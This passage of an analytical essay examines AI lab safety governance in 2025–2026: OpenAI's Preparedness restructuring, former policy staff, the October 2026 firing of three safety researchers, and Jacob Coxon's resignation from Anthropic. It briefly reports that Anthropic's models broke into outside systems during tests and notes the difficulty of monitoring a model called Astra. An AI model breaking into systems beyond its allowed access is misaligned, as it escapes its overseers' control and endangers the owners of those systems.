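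The disputed change to Preparedness came at the end of that month. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the company had research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took over particular risks. They disagree about whether a separate Preparedness team still exists alongside those leaders, which outsiders can't check without knowing who belongs to it and what they do. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

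### Central teams and scattered experts

Constantin's main worry was that no single team now assesses all of a model's risks together. If a new model fell just short of the thresholds for both hacking and AI research, the leader for each subject could reasonably clear it. Someone looking at both results might notice that the model could use its research ability to build better hacking tools, and ask for another test. Under the new arrangement, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would have to notice this.

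Splitting up Preparedness would not have removed a veto, however, because the team never had one. AGI Readiness had even less formal power.

Experts can also benefit from being spread across other teams. A hacking specialist who works beside the engineers training a model may hear about a dangerous ability months before launch, while it is still easy to fix. Many of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lacked that early notice. Google gave a similar reason for moving its Responsible Innovation staff closer to product reviews.

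Much depends on who the experts report to. Glaese is in charge of both the research team and the safety team, so she can settle arguments between them quickly. She also has to deliver better models, which gives her a reason to favour the research team. Safety staff would be better protected if they could take a disagreement to the advisory group or the board's safety committee without her permission.

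OpenAI's technical safety staff do not seem to have lost influence after July. Within about two months of the reported change, their tests helped slow Astra and stop GPT-6.1 Astra. But executives would probably have listened to safety staff under either structure so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Stronger evidence will come when a borderline test result threatens a launch date and there has been no recent scandal.

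Spreading a disbanded team across other departments probably reduces the influence of policy staff more than that of testers. Testers can bring a failed test to any meeting, whichever department they work in. An adviser on long-term policy depends much more on access to senior executives, and may lose it when the team's leader leaves and the adviser starts reporting to a product manager.

### What former policy staff say

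Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a researcher on the policy team, then as head of policy research and finally as a senior adviser. In his farewell post he wrote that he had already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do to prepare. He wanted to be more independent and to work on questions that concerned the whole industry. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable at a company, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they now made it too hard for him to publish on the subjects that mattered to him.

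Brundage did not cite a lost argument about a launch among his reasons for leaving. He did disagree with OpenAI's leaders about other things, such as whether to cooperate with China on AI safety, which he favoured, or compete with it, as Altman preferred. But his post suggests that he left because the job no longer suited his plans.

Brundage also reported having had influence, and counted the start of OpenAI's programme for outside testers and its first system cards among his achievements. Both affect the terms of a release, because outside testers can find a fault in time to fix it, and staff who must publish a safety report have to finish the tests it describes. This is his own account, and technical staff did much of the testing. Other labs have since adopted both practices, so OpenAI might have done so without him, but it adopted them early, when there was little outside pressure. Together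 with the staged release of GPT-2, on which he also worked, the two practices are some of the best evidence that policy researchers had a lasting effect on how a lab releases its models.

Kokotajlo was less positive, telling Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. The company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was right, power had shifted within the policy staff from people who studied risks to people who dealt with governments and the press. His complaint was about research papers, though, so it doesn't show that these staff could also block a model's release.

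Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy research and then on Brundage's team, testified at the 2026 Musk trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. After the board crisis of 2023, she worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than their predecessors. When OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness, members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She testified that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done."

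Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, presumably expecting her evidence to help him. But she was modest about what she knew, and her account fits Brundage's. Both left when the company no longer had a place for the work they cared about most, and neither has said that a particular release made them resign. Their accounts are good evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed, but much weaker evidence of how often executives had followed the team's advice before that.

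Current employees who publicly describe their influence are often managers defending their own programmes, such as Natasha Crampton at Microsoft. Most other accounts come from people who had a reason to leave.

Some former policy staff also put pressure on OpenAI through a letter and a court brief. In 2025 Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, who had both worked on policy research there, joined technical colleagues and outsiders in a letter opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. Fortune reported that the two, with Kokotajlo and others, had also supported a court brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees may have strengthened the officials' position, but the attorneys general had legal power over the restructuring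 and may have reached the same view without them.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a safety programme manager, Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation and on its commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. None of the three belonged to a policy team, though a programme manager's work can overlap with governance.

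OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, of a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

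The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied giving *The Information* a story about the difficulty of monitoring Astra, and denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

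Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to.

The explanations that Korbak and Wang reported are quite specific, and OpenAI could respond to them without revealing technical secrets. It could say whether Korbak shared something he had been told not to, or whether Wang opened the executive's messages after she had stopped recruiting. But employers often avoid discussing former employees for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence is not strong evidence against it. The three also have an obvious interest in defending their reputations.

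The dispute resembles earlier ones. Google accused Mitchell of taking confidential files. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team. He said OpenAI's stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, and that he had earlier upset executives by sending the board a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, called this the story "according to Leopold".

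Confidentiality rules are especially risky for people who investigate safety problems, because they have to collect evidence and often have to show it to someone else. This gives them more chances to make a mistake, and makes it easier for a company that wants to remove a critic to find a reason. But labs have secrets that competitors and foreign governments want to steal, and they can't let every employee decide what to share. It would help to know whether OpenAI keeps staff who break the same rules but haven't criticised the company.

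Even a justified dismissal can discourage others from speaking up if they don't know what the offence was. According to the letter, current employees were already "afraid to speak". OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving the full findings to its board's safety committee and letting the committee say publicly whether it agrees.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict outside auditors. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, but the first phase gave assessors less access than Altman had promised.

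### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that AI labs were "gambling with our lives." He worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on policy or safety. According to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), he had spent about three years in pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, only four months of it at Anthropic, and gave up his equity when he left. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days.

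Part of the resignation's effect came from the public support of Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science research. Within hours, he wrote that Coxon was "correct" and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for the problem (Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Coxon had quit after four months, so Anthropic could have dismissed him as badly informed, but that is much harder when one of its senior safety researchers agrees with him.

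Dozens of members of Congress called for action that week. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from lab employees. Some wanted to ban superintelligence, while others wanted a new committee or a compulsory off switch. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong."

Coxon's resignation at most made the Senate's AI safety bill more urgent. Senator John Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had already been working on the legislation "for quite a while", although The News International wrote that Coxon's letter had brought him, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar together on it. Two days after the resignation, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. They were considering a "duty of care",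 under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

By 29 September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a separate AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

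Anthropic later made a more concrete change. When Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model, he also said it was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay affected the kind of work Coxon had done, and the reassigned staff moved to the kind of work Hubinger does.

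Nobody has shown that either man caused the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the decision proactive and saying it did not follow any safety or security incident. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and its models had broken into outside systems during tests earlier in the year. Hubinger and other worried employees may have argued internally for the pause for months, or Amodei may have decided on it himself.

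Coxon's resignation therefore prompted legislators to speak out much faster than the employees who stayed appear to have influenced Anthropic, but it led to no federal law within its first month. Anthropic's change set the company back by weeks, when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If employees who stayed had even a modest part in that change, they may have achieved more than Coxon did. Coxon and those who stayed also helped each other, since Hubinger's support made the resignation harder to dismiss, and the public alarm may have strengthened the case for caution inside the company.

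Coxon was an engineer with no policy role, so his resignation is not evidence that policy staff were powerless. It does suggest that an engineer can sometimes get more attention from legislators than a lab's whole government relations department, because legislators know that lobbyists speak for the company.

New York's City Council tried to use that kind of testimony by inviting Coxon to a hearing on 5 October with Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. OpenAI, Meta and Google each chose a policy executive as their representative, while Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who runs its technical team that tests for dangerous abilities. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). David Franklin received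 about $24.6 million under a similar federal rule for exposing the marketing of Neurontin. AI penalties may be too small to have the same effect. A quarter of California's maximum fine of $1 million, for example, would be $250,000, which could be much less than the equity a senior employee would give up by leaving.
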